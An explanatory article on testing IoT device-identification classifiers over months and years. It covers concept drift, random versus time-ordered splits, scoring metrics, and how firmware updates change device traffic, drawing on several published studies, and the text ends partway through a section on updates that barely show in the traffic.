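# Testing learned classifiers over months and years: behavioural drift, firmware change and what short datasets miss

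## Classifiers, drift and firmware: the basic terms

A learned classifier is a program that assigns inputs to classes using rules fitted to labelled examples. Spam filters, malware detectors and software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms all work this way. Developers usually test a classifier on data gathered over a few hours or days, and operators then run it for months or years. In that time, manufacturers revise their products and people change their habits, so the labelled examples become outdated. A test that spans months or years measures how these changes affect the classifier's answers.

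Device identification means naming the make and model of a connected device from the traffic it sends and receives. In a home, cameras, speakers, plugs and thermostats (part of the "Internet of Things", or IoT) connect through the router. The householder or the internet provider wants to know which is which, because a camera with a known security flaw needs different treatment from a kettle. Kolcun, Popescu and colleagues (2021) argued in *Revisiting IoT Device Identification* that the router is a natural place to identify IoT devices, since they cannot do their jobs without using the network.

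A classifier can label devices by make and model or at other levels of detail. Kostas and Kostas (2026), in *IoT Device Identification with Machine Learning*, place make and model between a finer level, where each physical unit is its own class, and a coarser one, where all cameras share one class. The devices in one public collection from Aalto University fall into 27 makes and models but only 15 functional classes, so a score at one level cannot be used in place of a score at another.

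### From packets to a device name

Suppose a smart plug sends a few packets to its manufacturer's server, the server answers, and the connection closes. That exchange is a flow, a single network conversation summarised by the counts, sizes and timings of its packets. The router groups packets into a flow if they share the same two addresses, two port numbers and transport protocol. Kolcun and colleagues closed a flow's record after ten seconds without packets, or after thirty seconds if packets kept coming, and then started a new one.

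From each record they computed features, the values that a classifier receives in place of the raw traffic. These included the number of packets and bytes in each direction, the duration, the mean and spread of packet sizes and of the gaps between packets, and the server's domain name. For the plug, a row might contain 9 packets out, 8 in, 1,900 bytes out, 3,400 in, an average gap of 40 milliseconds, and the manufacturer's domain. They left out IP addresses, which can change whenever a cloud provider moves a server, and kept only the last two parts of each domain name because the earlier parts often varied.

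The row then goes to the classifier. A common type is the random forest, a collection of decision trees. Each tree is a chain of yes/no tests on the features (is the largest packet over 220 bytes?) that ends in a device name, and the forest returns the name with the most votes. *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling* (Azizi, Okui and colleagues, 2026) used a forest of 100 trees on 22 features of encrypted web traffic. If 83 of the 100 trees vote for the plug, the router gets that name and a rough confidence score of 0.83.

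### Training, testing and the split

Training means fitting the rules to flows that already carry the right name. Researchers mostly get these flows from a test bed, a laboratory set of real devices whose traffic they record and label. Kolcun and colleagues ran 41 devices for 27 weeks and separated the devices' packets by hardware address. Azizi and colleagues recorded 21 device types for more than two years. Labels cost far more outside the laboratory, so an operator has a label budget, the share of new data it can afford to label. On Azizi's test bed, labelling everything in the two years after training would have meant labelling about 33,000 flows a week.

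Testing scores a classifier on flows that were not used to train it, and the score depends on how those flows are chosen. A random split divides the data into training and test sets without regard to time. Azizi and colleagues trained a forest on a random 70% of their flows from October to December 2021 and tested it on the other 30%, where it reached a macro F1 of 0.974 out of a possible 1. They chose a random split so that both sets would come from the same distribution. They then ran the forest on two further years of traffic as a frozen classifier, meaning one that is not retrained after its first training, and its performance began to fall around the middle of 2022.

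A random split can put near-copies of test flows in the training set. Suppose the plug reports once a minute and each report looks much like the last. If every flow has a 30% chance of landing in the test set, about 9% of test flows (0.3 × 0.3) will have both of their neighbours in time there too. The other 91% will have a near-copy, one minute older or newer, in the training set. *Machine Learning for QoS Prediction in Vehicular Communication* (2023) describes the same effect in radio measurements from moving cars, where consecutive samples from one device often end up on opposite sides of the split.

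Real traffic is even more repetitive than this suggests. In *When Simple Model Just Works*, Jerabek, Luxemburk and colleagues (2025) found that in more than half of twelve public traffic data sets, over 50% of the flows were redundant, with packet sequences identical to others in the set. Programs and their automatic updates make the same requests over and over. A very simple classifier that copies the label of the closest training flow did better on data sets with more same-class duplicates (a rank correlation of 0.74). With a random split of such data, much of a classifier's score comes from recalling flows already in the training set.

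A time-ordered split divides the data so that every training example is older than every test example. Jerabek and colleagues compared this with a random split on a month of traffic from the Czech research network. Their simple classifier scored 79.4% accuracy on the random split. When trained on the first week alone, it scored 75.5%, 71.9% and 71.0% on the next three weeks.

The gap varies between datasets, so no fixed correction works for all of them. Sharma, Saini and Behl (2026), in *The Split Protocol Decides the Result*, found a far larger gap on recordings of mobile apps, where macro F1 fell from 0.992 to about 0.4. Each recording held a single app, so a classifier could identify the app largely by recognising the recording. The recordings also spanned five months of changing app versions and network conditions. On the Czech data, however, they got 0.781 with both splits. They sorted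 flows into 18 broad categories, whereas Jerabek and colleagues used 102 services. Sharma's training set, the earliest flows of the month, may also have extended past a disruption in the second week that Jerabek's did not cover.

### Scoring the answers

The obvious score is accuracy, the share of flows that get the right name. Kostas and Kostas point out that if one camera produces 90% of a home's traffic, a program that labels every flow "camera" is 90% accurate but identifies no other device. Precision and recall are calculated for each device. Precision is the share of flows given a device's name that came from that device. Recall is the share of a device's flows that were given its name.

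*Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) includes a table of 100 classified examples in three classes. The version below relabels classes A, B and C as camera, speaker and plug.

| True device | Named camera | Named speaker | Named plug | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera (50 flows) | 45 | 3 | 2 | 83.3% | 90.0% | 86.5% |
| Speaker (30 flows) | 5 | 25 | 0 | 73.5% | 83.3% | 78.1% |
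| Plug (20 flows) | 4 | 6 | 10 | 83.3% | 50.0% | 62.5% |

The classifier labelled 12 flows as the plug's, 10 of them correctly, so precision for the plug is 10/12. The plug sent 20 flows, so recall is 10/20. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class, here 75.7%. Accuracy is higher, at 80%, because the plug's low F1 counts for a third of macro F1, while the plug sent only a fifth of the flows.

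Macro F1 can also refer to a second formula. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found that some researchers average precision and recall over the classes and then take the harmonic mean. This gives 77.2% on the table above. The two formulas can differ by as much as 0.5 in extreme cases, so anyone comparing results across years should check that they all use the same one.

AUCPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures the quality of a classifier's scores rather than of the labels it assigns. It runs from 0 to 1 and is common where classes are unequal in size. For example, suppose ten flows, three of them from the plug, are ranked by the forest's score for "plug". If the true plug flows are at ranks 1, 3 and 6, precision at those ranks is 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6. Each of the three flows adds a third to recall, so the area is the average of these precisions, 0.72. The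 function *average_precision_score* in the Python library scikit-learn uses this method. According to its documentation, joining the points with straight lines instead can give a result that is too optimistic.

An AUCPR means little without the share of positives, since ranking at random scores about that share (0.3 in the example). Baygin and colleagues scored one classifier on two groups with identical score patterns. Its AUCPR was 0.918 where half the cases were positive and 0.463 where 5% were. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reject the common belief that AUCPR is generally the better measure when classes are unequal. In a test over time, AUCPR can fall simply because a device became rarer.

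### Three ways the data can change

Write x for the features of a flow and y for the device that sent it. P(x, y) is then the probability of meeting a flow with those features from that device, and it factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x) = P(y) · P(x|y)

Concept drift is change after training in this joint distribution of inputs and labels. The factors show where the change can sit.

The distribution of inputs, P(x), can change without changing which label each input indicates. Azizi and colleagues give the example of the Philips Hue Bridge, a hub for light bulbs. In the first week after training, the bridge's flows covered only some of the feature values in the training data. A statistical comparison of the two periods would show a clear difference, yet the forest still recognised nearly all of the flows because every value fell inside a range it had already learned.

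The class shares, P(y), can also change. For example, a household may buy several more plugs of a model it already owns. Each behaves like the old one, but plugs now send a much larger share of the traffic. This matters where devices resemble each other. Suppose a tenth of the flows from plugs and a tenth of the flows from cameras are of a kind that no other device sends. If plugs and cameras each produce 20% of all flows, such a flow is equally likely to come from either. If plugs rise to 60% and cameras stay at 20%, the odds are three to one that it came from a plug. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) note in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* that a change in P(y) can therefore change P(y|x) too. An operator who knows the new shares can correct the probabilities fairly easily with Bayes' theorem, using a method set out in *Shift Happens* (2021). Changes in class shares can also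 affect evaluation scores. In Baygin and colleagues' two groups, recall at a fixed threshold was 68% in both, but precision was 94.4% in one and 47.2% in the group where positives were rare.

The most damaging change is in P(y|x), the link between inputs and labels. Azizi and colleagues show a flow from a Google Nest Mini, a smart speaker, that the forest misidentified as an Apple HomePod. Two of the flow's 22 features, both counts of bytes in the reverse direction, lay outside anything the HomePod had produced in training, but the rest fitted. The forest's rules still linked that sort of flow to a HomePod, although the link no longer held. The two unusual values show that the inputs had changed too. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) notes that these categories overlap but differ in practice, because detecting a change in P(y|x) typically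 requires labelled data.

Writers use these terms inconsistently. According to *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), many call a change in P(x) "virtual drift" or "data drift" and reserve "concept drift" for a change in P(y|x) alone. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) uses the wide sense, any change in P(x, y), which suits an operator who sees a score fall and does not yet know why. Behavioural drift is narrower in a different way, covering only change over time in how the classified things behave, and so in the inputs they produce. The household with its extra plugs has concept drift in the wide sense but no behavioural drift.

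The speed of drift also affects how often a classifier needs testing. In sudden drift, one distribution abruptly replaces another. This happened in the Czech data when Google changed the certificates of most of its services within a week, which shifted the feature values. In gradual drift, the old and new distributions coexist for a while, as they would if a manufacturer sent an update to a few thousand plugs at a time. In recurring drift, an earlier distribution returns, as it would for a thermostat that is busy in winter and quiet in summer.

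However, a recovering score is weak evidence of recurrence. The forest recognised a JVCKENWOOD smart-home hub well until late February 2023, poorly until early August, and then well again. Azizi and colleagues plotted the hub's traffic and found that the flows after August formed new patterns, unlike those in training, which the forest's rules happened to classify correctly.

### Firmware, setting and the question to ask

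Firmware is the software built into a device, which its maker can replace remotely. Some devices, such as Amazon's Alexa speakers, install new versions automatically. Others install them only after the owner confirms the update in an app. According to Andrews, Oikonomou and colleagues (2025), in *IoT Firmware Version Identification Using Transfer Learning with Twin Neural Networks*, to check for updates, owners have to read the release notes on the maker's website, compare the version number with the one in the device's app, and repeat this for every device in the house. Many owners don't do this. The paper cites a flaw in Hikvision cameras for which over 80,000 internet-reachable devices still lacked the fix a year later. A classifier may therefore have to handle devices of the same model running different firmware versions at the same time.

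An update can change which servers a device contacts and how it talks to them, so the date of each update is worth recording. A version log is a dated record of which firmware or software each device ran. Andrews and colleagues found no such record in the public data sets they considered. Kolcun and colleagues confirmed no updates by hand during their 27 weeks, but some devices may have updated themselves unnoticed. Software changes can also happen off the device. Google's certificates were on its servers, so a log of firmware alone would not have recorded changes to them.

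Ecological validity is how well test conditions represent conditions of use. Kolcun and colleagues acknowledged that their devices stood mostly idle in a laboratory and that their training data included no laptops or phones. They expected accuracy to fall faster in real homes.

Baygin and colleagues advise choosing the split only after deciding what will be new when the classifier goes into use. For a router, that could be a later month in the same house or a different house, and a classifier might work in one case and fail in the other. Azizi's 0.974 was measured in one laboratory during the same three months that supplied the training data, so it doesn't show how the classifier would perform in either case. A benchmark should measure how well a classifier works at a stated time after training, in a stated setting.

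## How far accuracy falls after the test data end

Researchers measure the decline in accuracy by testing a frozen classifier on later traffic. Four studies of device identification did this, over periods from 17 days to two years. Kolcun and colleagues followed one laboratory for 27 weeks. Pashamokhtari, Okui and colleagues (*Quantifying and Managing Impacts of Concept Drifts on IoT Traffic Inference*, 2023) followed 12 homes for 47 days. Maali, Alrawi and McCann (*Evaluating Machine Learning-Based IoT Device Identification Models for Security Applications*, 2025) rebuilt other researchers' methods and tested them up to a year after training. Azizi and colleagues tested one forest classifier for two years.

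| Study | Setting | Training data | Later data | Source of the starting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolcun and colleagues | 41 devices, one laboratory | 9 weeks | The other 18 weeks | Whole weeks, mostly training flows |
| Pashamokhtari and colleagues | 24 device types in each of 12 homes | 30 days | 17 days | The training flows |
| Maali and colleagues | Laboratories in the UK and the US | December 2022 | 1 week to 12 months | A baseline set of idle and active traffic |
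| Azizi and colleagues | 21 device types, one laboratory | 3 months | 2 years | Unseen flows from the same 3 months |

The last column matters because a fall is the difference between two scores. A classifier does better on the flows it was trained on, so taking the starting score from those flows makes the fall look larger than time alone would make it.

### Losses within weeks

Kolcun and colleagues divided their 27 weeks into three periods of about nine weeks. They trained six classifiers on each period and tested each one on every week. One forest used an hour of traffic at a time, including lists of the domains, ports and encryption settings the device used. A convolutional network, a neural network that looks for local patterns in a grid of numbers, read the first 250 bytes of each of the first ten packets in a flow. The simplest classifiers used only the sizes of the packets a device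 sent and received in one second.

| Classifier | Input | Average fall in F1 outside the training period |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage random forest | One hour of traffic | 18 points |
| Convolutional network | Raw bytes from each flow | 21 points |
| Random forest | Packet sizes in one second | 12 points |
| Decision tree | Packet sizes in one second | 13 points |
| Random forest | Flow features and domain name | 20 points |
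| Fully connected neural network | Flow features and domain name | 21 points |

In the worst cases, accuracy fell by about 40 points. The drop grew with the time between the training and test periods, whether the test weeks came before or after training. Half of the comparisons between periods run backwards (a classifier trained on the last period and tested on the first, for example), so these averages don't exactly predict how accuracy will fall on later data, which is what an operator needs to know.

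For all six types, classifiers trained on the first and second periods had nearly parallel scores throughout the third. If they had been failing for separate reasons, their good and bad weeks would not have coincided. Kolcun and colleagues concluded that the traffic had changed. Week 2 was a smaller example. Most classifiers' scores dropped suddenly that week, but most of those with week 2 in their training data did well. The exception was the convolutional network, which scored below 40%. Kolcun and colleagues did not investigate the cause of these changes. A firmware update or a recording fault could have produced them.

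The evidence that accuracy falls is stronger than the evidence for how far it falls. Kolcun and colleagues trained on a random 80% of the flows in a period, then tested on all the flows from each week, so most of the flows behind the near-perfect starting scores had been used in training. The forests trained on flow features took up 100 to 150 gigabytes each, or at least six kilobytes for each of some 16 million training flows. The 19 features of a flow would fit in a few hundred bytes, so a forest that large can store much of its training set and repeat the labels.

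In an earlier study, the same group found losses over an even shorter time. Kolcun, Popescu and colleagues (2020), in *The Case for Retraining of ML Models for IoT Device Identification*, trained five types of classifier on one to seven days of idle traffic from 43 devices and tested them up to 14 days later. All five lost accuracy, though less when trained on more days of traffic.

Accuracy also fell over time in real homes. Pashamokhtari and colleagues gave 12 households identical sets of 24 devices and collected 6.3 million flows. They trained a forest for each home on the first 30 days and tested it on the last 17. Accuracy fell in every home, by about 13% on average. The falls ranged from just over 6% to over 27%, so a study of a single home could have found any figure in that range. Because the homes had the same makes and models in the same weeks, the differences must come from how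 people used and set up the devices, from the home networks, or from chance.

Pashamokhtari and colleagues also used accuracy on the training flows as their starting score, and compared it only with accuracy on later flows. The 13% fall is therefore best read as an upper estimate of the effect of 17 days. For example, if a forest scores 0.95 on its training flows, 0.90 on unseen flows from the same month and 0.82 on flows from the following weeks, the measured fall is 13 points, but five of those points are unrelated to time.

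### What a three-month test would have missed

Maali and colleagues had 15 devices in a UK laboratory and 75 in a US one. They rebuilt published methods, trained them on traffic from December 2022, tested them at seven intervals during 2023 and scored them by AUCPR.

The four groups of methods are random forests, LightGBM, neural networks and TF-IDF. Random forests and LightGBM both use decision trees, but LightGBM builds them one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. The neural networks are a convolutional network and three LSTMs, which read a sequence in order and carry information from one step to the next. TF-IDF compares how often a device looks up each domain name and gives more weight to names that few devices use.

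The "no gap" column comes from a separate experiment, in which Maali and colleagues tested with the same mixture of idle and active traffic as in training.

| Main features (method) | Start | No gap | 1 wk | 2 wk | 3 wk | 1 mo | 3 mo | 6 mo | 12 mo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow size, flags, ports, address (LightGBM) | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
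| Packet and byte counts (LightGBM) | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Ports, domains, ciphers, timing (random forest) | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Bytes sent (random forest) | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Packet header fields (LSTM) | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
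| Connection fields (LSTM) | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Packet length and timing (LSTM) | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Flow statistics (convolutional network) | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Domain lookups (TF-IDF) | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.54 |

The random forest in the third row showed no loss after three weeks, but its score fell from 0.87 to 0.80, or about 8%, after three months and to 0.29 after six. Someone who stopped testing at three months and extended a straight line through 0.87 and 0.80 would have predicted a score of about 0.73 at six months.

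A three-month test would also have given the wrong ranking. The forest then scored 0.80 against 0.61 for the domain-lookup method, but three months later the domain-lookup method scored 0.62, more than twice the forest's score. A single test at the end of the year would have shown a 57% loss for the forest and missed the 67% loss at six months.

Maali and colleagues compared the feature values in the training and test data using the Population Stability Index, which measures how much the share of values in each range has changed. They treat 0.30 or more as a major shift. For this forest, the index stayed below 0.001 in the tests before six months and then went above 0.35, so it gave no early warning.

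They also tried to build a better forest. They selected ten of 117 features from the literature, tuned the forest's settings and tested seven versions with different subsets of the ten. The version they judged most effective scored 0.98 at the start, 0.93 at one month and 0.82 at three months, but only 0.27 at six. None of the seven scored above 0.28 at six months.

Maali and colleagues recorded no traffic between March and June 2023, so the drop could have happened in a day or over three months. A fault in the June recording could also have lowered the score, although the low score in December makes a one-off fault less likely.

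Small differences in the table mean little, since each cell is a single score with no measure of variation across repeated runs. The rise from 0.70 to 0.76 in the first row must come from the test data or from noise. Maali and colleagues say LightGBM adjusted to new patterns, but a frozen classifier cannot adjust.

Their account of the training data is also inconsistent. They describe the December 2022 recordings as idle and date the recordings of active use to February 2024, yet they say the December training set contained both. If the training set included any flows from February 2024, the test was not strictly time-ordered.

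### A collapse that time does not explain

In their introduction, Maali and colleagues report that performance fell by 19.32% after one week and by up to 85.90% after 52 weeks. These figures come from different methods, so they don't show one method's decline over a year. Both are relative to the starting score. The 19.32% is LightGBM's fall from 0.88 to 0.71, and the 85.90% is the first LSTM's fall from 0.78 to 0.11. That LSTM had already fallen to 0.14 after one week and reached 0.11 after three, so the full 85.90% loss had occurred by the third week.

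The four neural networks scored between 0.10 and 0.12 in the test with no time gap, as badly as they did a year later. The passage of time, even a single week, therefore does not explain the collapse.

Random ranking would also score about 0.11 on nine devices, because their shares of the flows average one ninth. Maali and colleagues plot the features of nine devices. If they tested the networks on the same nine, the networks could not tell the devices apart.

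Maali and colleagues blame overfitting, meaning that the networks learned details of the training traffic that did not carry over to other traffic. Another possibility is that the rebuilt versions were faulty or poorly set up, since Maali and colleagues had to rewrite the code for most of the methods, changed some input sizes and kept the original settings without tuning them for the new data. Their neural networks lost 54 to 65 points in one week, whereas those of Kolcun and colleagues lost about 21 points on average over periods of up to 18 weeks. The two studies used different scores, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that neural networks do not generally fail as quickly as Maali and colleagues found and that the rebuilt versions are worth checking.

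The test with no gap also affects how to read the other rows. The first LightGBM classifier lost 17 points in a week, but it lost ten points with no gap, so the week accounts for at most about seven. The domain-lookup method fell from 0.80 to 0.59 with no gap and then stayed between 0.60 and 0.65 for six months, so nearly all of its apparent decline was there from the beginning. The forest in the third row scored 0.86 with no gap and 0.87 after three weeks, so its later drop to 0.29 is much better evidence of change over time than the 85.90%.

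### Two years, device by device

Azizi and colleagues have the longest record and the cleanest starting score, 0.974 on unseen flows from the training months. They then scored the frozen forest on 3.38 million flows covering each week of 2022 and 2023. Macro F1 began to fall in mid-2022 and partly recovered in the second half of 2023. A three-month test starting in January 2022 would have ended before the decline began.

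They also plotted recall for each device type and found three patterns:

- **Persistence (6 types):** recall showed no significant drop in two years. The Philips Hue Bridge is the example they plot.
- **Decay (11 types):** recall fell overall. Their example is the Google Nest Mini.
- **Recovery (4 types):** recall fell and later rose again, as it did for the JVCKENWOOD hub.

The pattern a device appears to follow depends on when the test ends. Recall for the JVCKENWOOD hub fell only after almost 14 months, so it would have looked persistent in a one-year test but decaying in a test that ended in July 2023.

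An average over device types can hide a large drop in accuracy on one type. If F1 for one of 21 types falls from 1 to 0, macro F1 falls by only 1/21, or about 0.05, plus any drop in the scores of the devices it is mistaken for. An operator who watched only the average might take a complete failure to recognise one camera for ordinary variation.

Decay can also be abrupt. Azizi and colleagues retrained the forest each week on some newly labelled flows, but F1 for the Nest Mini still fell from 0.938 to 0.446 in the week beginning 30 July 2022, and to 0.389 the week after. The kind of error can also change. From late 2022 the frozen forest began to label a Wansview camera as an Apple HomePod, and later also as an Amazon Echo Dot. The camera's packet sizes were outside the range that the forest had learned for the HomePod, while its mismatch with the Echo Dot was mainly in the amount of data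 in each flow.

The three patterns describe only recall, so a device can count as persistent even if many of the flows labelled with its name come from other devices. Suppose the forest correctly labels 950 of 1,000 HomePod flows and also labels 50 flows from other devices as HomePod. Recall and precision are both 95%. If 900 Nest Mini flows then start to look like HomePod flows and get the same label, HomePod recall is still 95% but precision drops to 50%.

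The devices could still be told apart despite the decline. When Azizi and colleagues retrained the forest every week on all the new traffic with correct labels, recall became persistent for every type.

Their results come from one laboratory, one type of classifier and only traffic on the port used for encrypted web connections. These choices may explain why their forest stayed accurate for about six months while the classifiers in the other studies lost accuracy within weeks. The forest also had three months of training data, more than in any of the other studies, and its starting score was not measured on flows in its training data. No two of the four studies are similar enough in design to separate these explanations, so together they do not give a standard rate of decline.

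### Domain names and other stable features

Some device behaviour changes very little. Bremler-Barr, Meyuhas and colleagues (2022), in *It's Not Where You Are, It's Where You Are Registered*, examined traffic from 31 devices, which contacted a median of six domain names each. For most devices, the set of names stopped growing within a day. An Amazon Echo Plus contacted new IP addresses every day, but its domain names stayed the same. Smart TVs were an exception because they can connect to almost any content provider. Bremler-Barr and colleagues suspect that the sets settled quickly partly because researchers had tried all of each device's functions in the laboratory, so even short recordings contained rare events.

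In *Rapid IoT Device Identification at the Edge*, Thompson, Mandalari and Haddadi (2021) test a classifier that uses only the domain names a device looks up in its first 30 seconds on the network. They switched 30 devices off and on in 51,000 experiments and reached 82% accuracy in identifying the exact product. After training on two days of data, the classifier kept its accuracy for the following week. They also cite a claim that domain names stay stable for six months, and infer from it that the classifier might need updating only very rarely, though they say longer tests would be useful.

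The six-month claim comes from Mandalari, Dubois and colleagues (2021), who studied which connections a router could block without disabling a device in *Blocking without Breaking*. They listed the destinations that 31 devices contacted in May, July and October 2020, and the three lists were identical. They say destinations may change over longer periods, for example through firmware updates. They did not test a classifier. Thompson's classifier uses the frequency of lookups as its input, which can change even when the list of destinations stays the same.

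Direct tests of classifiers give mixed support. The domain-lookup method in Maali and colleagues' study was steady for six months, but at a score of only about 0.6. Their forest in the third row also used domain names, through a measure of how varied they were, and it had the lowest six-month score of any tree-based method. In Kolcun and colleagues' study, the classifiers that used domain names lost 18 to 21 points, while the two that used only packet sizes lost 12 and 13. Domain names may well be more stable than IP addresses, but adding them to a classifier does not ensure that it stays accurate.

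The setting limits all of this evidence. *Can Allowlists Capture the Variability of Home IoT Device Network Behavior?* (He, Bryson and colleagues) points out that earlier studies of devices' destinations typically took place in controlled laboratories. In a home, people may use functions that the researchers never tried.

### When a short test is enough

A short test is enough to reject a classifier that already fails. The four neural networks of Maali and colleagues scored 0.11 on traffic like the training data, so they can be ruled out for use without any follow-up. This conclusion applies to the versions tested. Before rejecting the method itself, a researcher would have to check that the code works and that the settings suit the data.

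A short test can also show that a loss begins early. Pashamokhtari and colleagues needed only 17 days to find a lower score in all 12 homes, but they would have had to test on unseen flows from the training month to measure how much of the drop was due to time.

A good score on a short test is much weaker evidence of lasting accuracy than a good score on a long one. Suppose a device changes in a way that breaks the classifier once every six months on average, at random times. The chance that a three-month test contains no such change is e^(−3/6), or about 61%. For a one-year test it is e^(−12/6), about 14%. A three-month test of many devices is more likely to include at least one change, but most of the devices will probably not change during the test.

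Short tests are also unreliable for choosing between classifiers. Pashamokhtari and colleagues repeatedly picked the best available classifier for homes that had supplied no training data. In nine of ten runs, at least one home had a different best classifier in the last 17 days than in the first month.

A test should last as long as the classifier will run unchanged. The random forest that scored 0.87 after a week would be a reasonable choice for an operator who plans to replace it every week, but for one who plans to leave it in place for six months, the relevant score is 0.29.

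## What a firmware or software update does to a classifier

The score of one forest in the year-long test fell to 0.29 during a gap in the recordings. A firmware update is an obvious possible cause, because it can change a device's traffic within minutes, and the change can last. Few studies trace a change in accuracy to a particular update. Those that do cover home devices and hospital machines, and their results range from a collapse in accuracy to an improvement.

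### From an update to a wrong name

An update affects a classifier only if it changes the features the classifier uses. The table lists five things an update can change in a device's traffic, with an observed case of each. The Dropcam camera case comes from Sivanathan (2019), *IoT Behavioral Monitoring via Network Traffic Analysis*, a doctoral thesis at the University of New South Wales. The other devices were in the laboratory of Andrews and colleagues. TLS is the standard encryption for web connections, and UDP is a protocol for sending packets without first opening a connection.

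| What changes | Features affected | Observed case |
|---|---|---|
| Servers contacted | Domain names, number of lookups | Tapo L530e bulb: a different hostname |
| Protocols and ports | Port numbers, traffic per protocol | TP-Link HS110 plug: new UDP messages on the local network |
| Encryption settings | TLS version, list of ciphers | HS110: from TLS 1.0 to TLS 1.2 |
| Packet sizes | Mean and largest size, total bytes | HS110: encrypted packets to its server of 172 bytes before, 130 after |
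| Reporting interval | Gaps between packets, bytes per minute | Dropcam: same packet sizes, fewer packets |

One change can alter several features. Different TLS versions can add different numbers of bytes to the same message, so the HS110's packets may be smaller simply because its encryption changed.

Suppose one tree in a forest separates the plug from a camera by testing whether the largest packet in a flow exceeds 150 bytes. The plug's largest packet exceeds that size before the update but not after, so the flow now goes down the branch that ends in "camera". Trees that do not test packet size vote as before. If 83 of 100 trees voted for the plug and the update switches 30 of them to "camera", the plug still wins with 53 votes, and the router gets the right name with less confidence. If the update switches 40 trees, the plug keeps only 43 votes. It then loses if the other 17 trees also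 vote for the camera. Because the update changes all flows of that kind in the same way, the wrong name can appear on nearly all of them at once.

### The Dropcam upgrade

Sivanathan recorded traffic from laboratory devices from October 2016 to March 2017 and fitted a separate model to each device type. Once a minute, the system calculated 64 numbers from a device's traffic, such as average packet sizes and byte rates over windows of up to eight minutes. The Dropcam model consisted of 128 clusters of minutes with similar traffic from the training data. It accepted a new minute only if the values fell inside the nearest cluster.

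A single rejection means little, so Sivanathan combined the answers into a consistency score S between 0 and 1, updated every minute:

S(t) = S(t−1) · e^λ / (1 + S(t−1) · (e^λ − 1))

Each step multiplies the odds, S/(1−S), by e^λ, where λ is 0.0064 after an acceptance and −0.0511 after a rejection. Starting from 0.5, the score S takes 12 hours of unbroken acceptances to reach 0.99, but only an hour and a half of unbroken rejections to reach 0.01. Sivanathan kept the score between those two values.

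A rejection moves the score eight times as far as an acceptance, so the score falls whenever the model rejects more than about 11% of minutes (0.0064 ÷ 0.0575). If the model still accepted 85% of the camera's traffic, the score would fall from the top of the scale to the bottom in about three days. The score works as an alarm, but a value of 0.01 does not mean that the model recognises only 1% of the traffic.

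The Dropcam's score stayed high through November. The camera went offline on 5 December and came back on 25 December, when its score dropped to 0.01. The score stayed there throughout January, apart from brief rises to 0.2 or 0.3. Sivanathan inspected the packets by hand. The camera still sent 156-byte packets to its server and received 66-byte packets, but it exchanged fewer of them. Upstream traffic had fallen from 1,896 to 1,120 bits per second and downstream traffic from 584 to 424. At 156 bytes per packet, the upstream rate fell from about 1.5 packets per second to 0.9. A classifier that used only packet sizes would have received almost the same values as before.

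Sivanathan attributed the change to a firmware upgrade, which the Dropcam installs automatically when it reboots. Adding two weeks of the new traffic (25 December to 7 January) to the training data restored the score to its old level. The timing, the altered packet rate and the automatic installation are strong evidence of an upgrade, but a log of the camera's firmware version before and after the change would have settled the matter.

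### One forest, three upgraded devices

Sivanathan also trained a single random forest to distinguish 17 device types, using 112 features recorded from October to December, and tested it on data from January to March. The forest classified the Dropcam correctly more than 97% of the time. A model of one device reacts to a change in any feature, whereas a forest reacts only to changes in the features that distinguish devices. On simulated attacks, which also alter traffic, Sivanathan's per-device models rejected 92.6% of the attack minutes, while a forest rejected only 34.6%.

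The Dropcam result is weaker support for this explanation than it looks. The forest's training period ran to 31 December, so it included the camera's first week back online after the upgrade. The forest may have handled the change because it was trained on examples of the new behaviour.

The forest did much worse on an HP printer. It recognised the printer in the first week of January, but the printer then went offline for about a month. When the printer returned on 11 February, the forest labelled most of its traffic as a Belkin switch, with low confidence. Over the three months, 39.8% of the printer's test instances were mislabelled this way. Sivanathan checked the packets by hand and confirmed a firmware upgrade.

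A Philips Hue bulb changed its behaviour on 15 February, and Sivanathan's manual check again found a legitimate cause. The forest's average confidence fell from 0.93 to 0.50, yet it still classified 94.0% of the bulb's instances correctly over the whole test. An operator who watched only accuracy would have noticed the change in the printer but not the one in the bulb, and the bulb's next update might have been enough to change its label.

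Retraining with two additional weeks of traffic from February fixed both problems. The retrained forest recognised 97.7% of the printer's instances, and its average confidence in correct answers for the bulb was 0.975, although its recall for the bulb fell slightly, from 94.0% to 91.7%. The added two weeks were within the test period, so if Sivanathan kept the January-to-March test set, part of the improved score comes from traffic older than the newest training data.

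### Updates that barely show in the traffic

Sivanathan found these upgrades because a score had fallen, so the method misses any update that doesn't affect the score. Andrews and colleagues started with known updates. They recorded 12 devices for 11 days. Each device ran one firmware version for the first seven days, and the devices used to test a change ran another for the last four. They then tested whether they could detect the change from the traffic alone.

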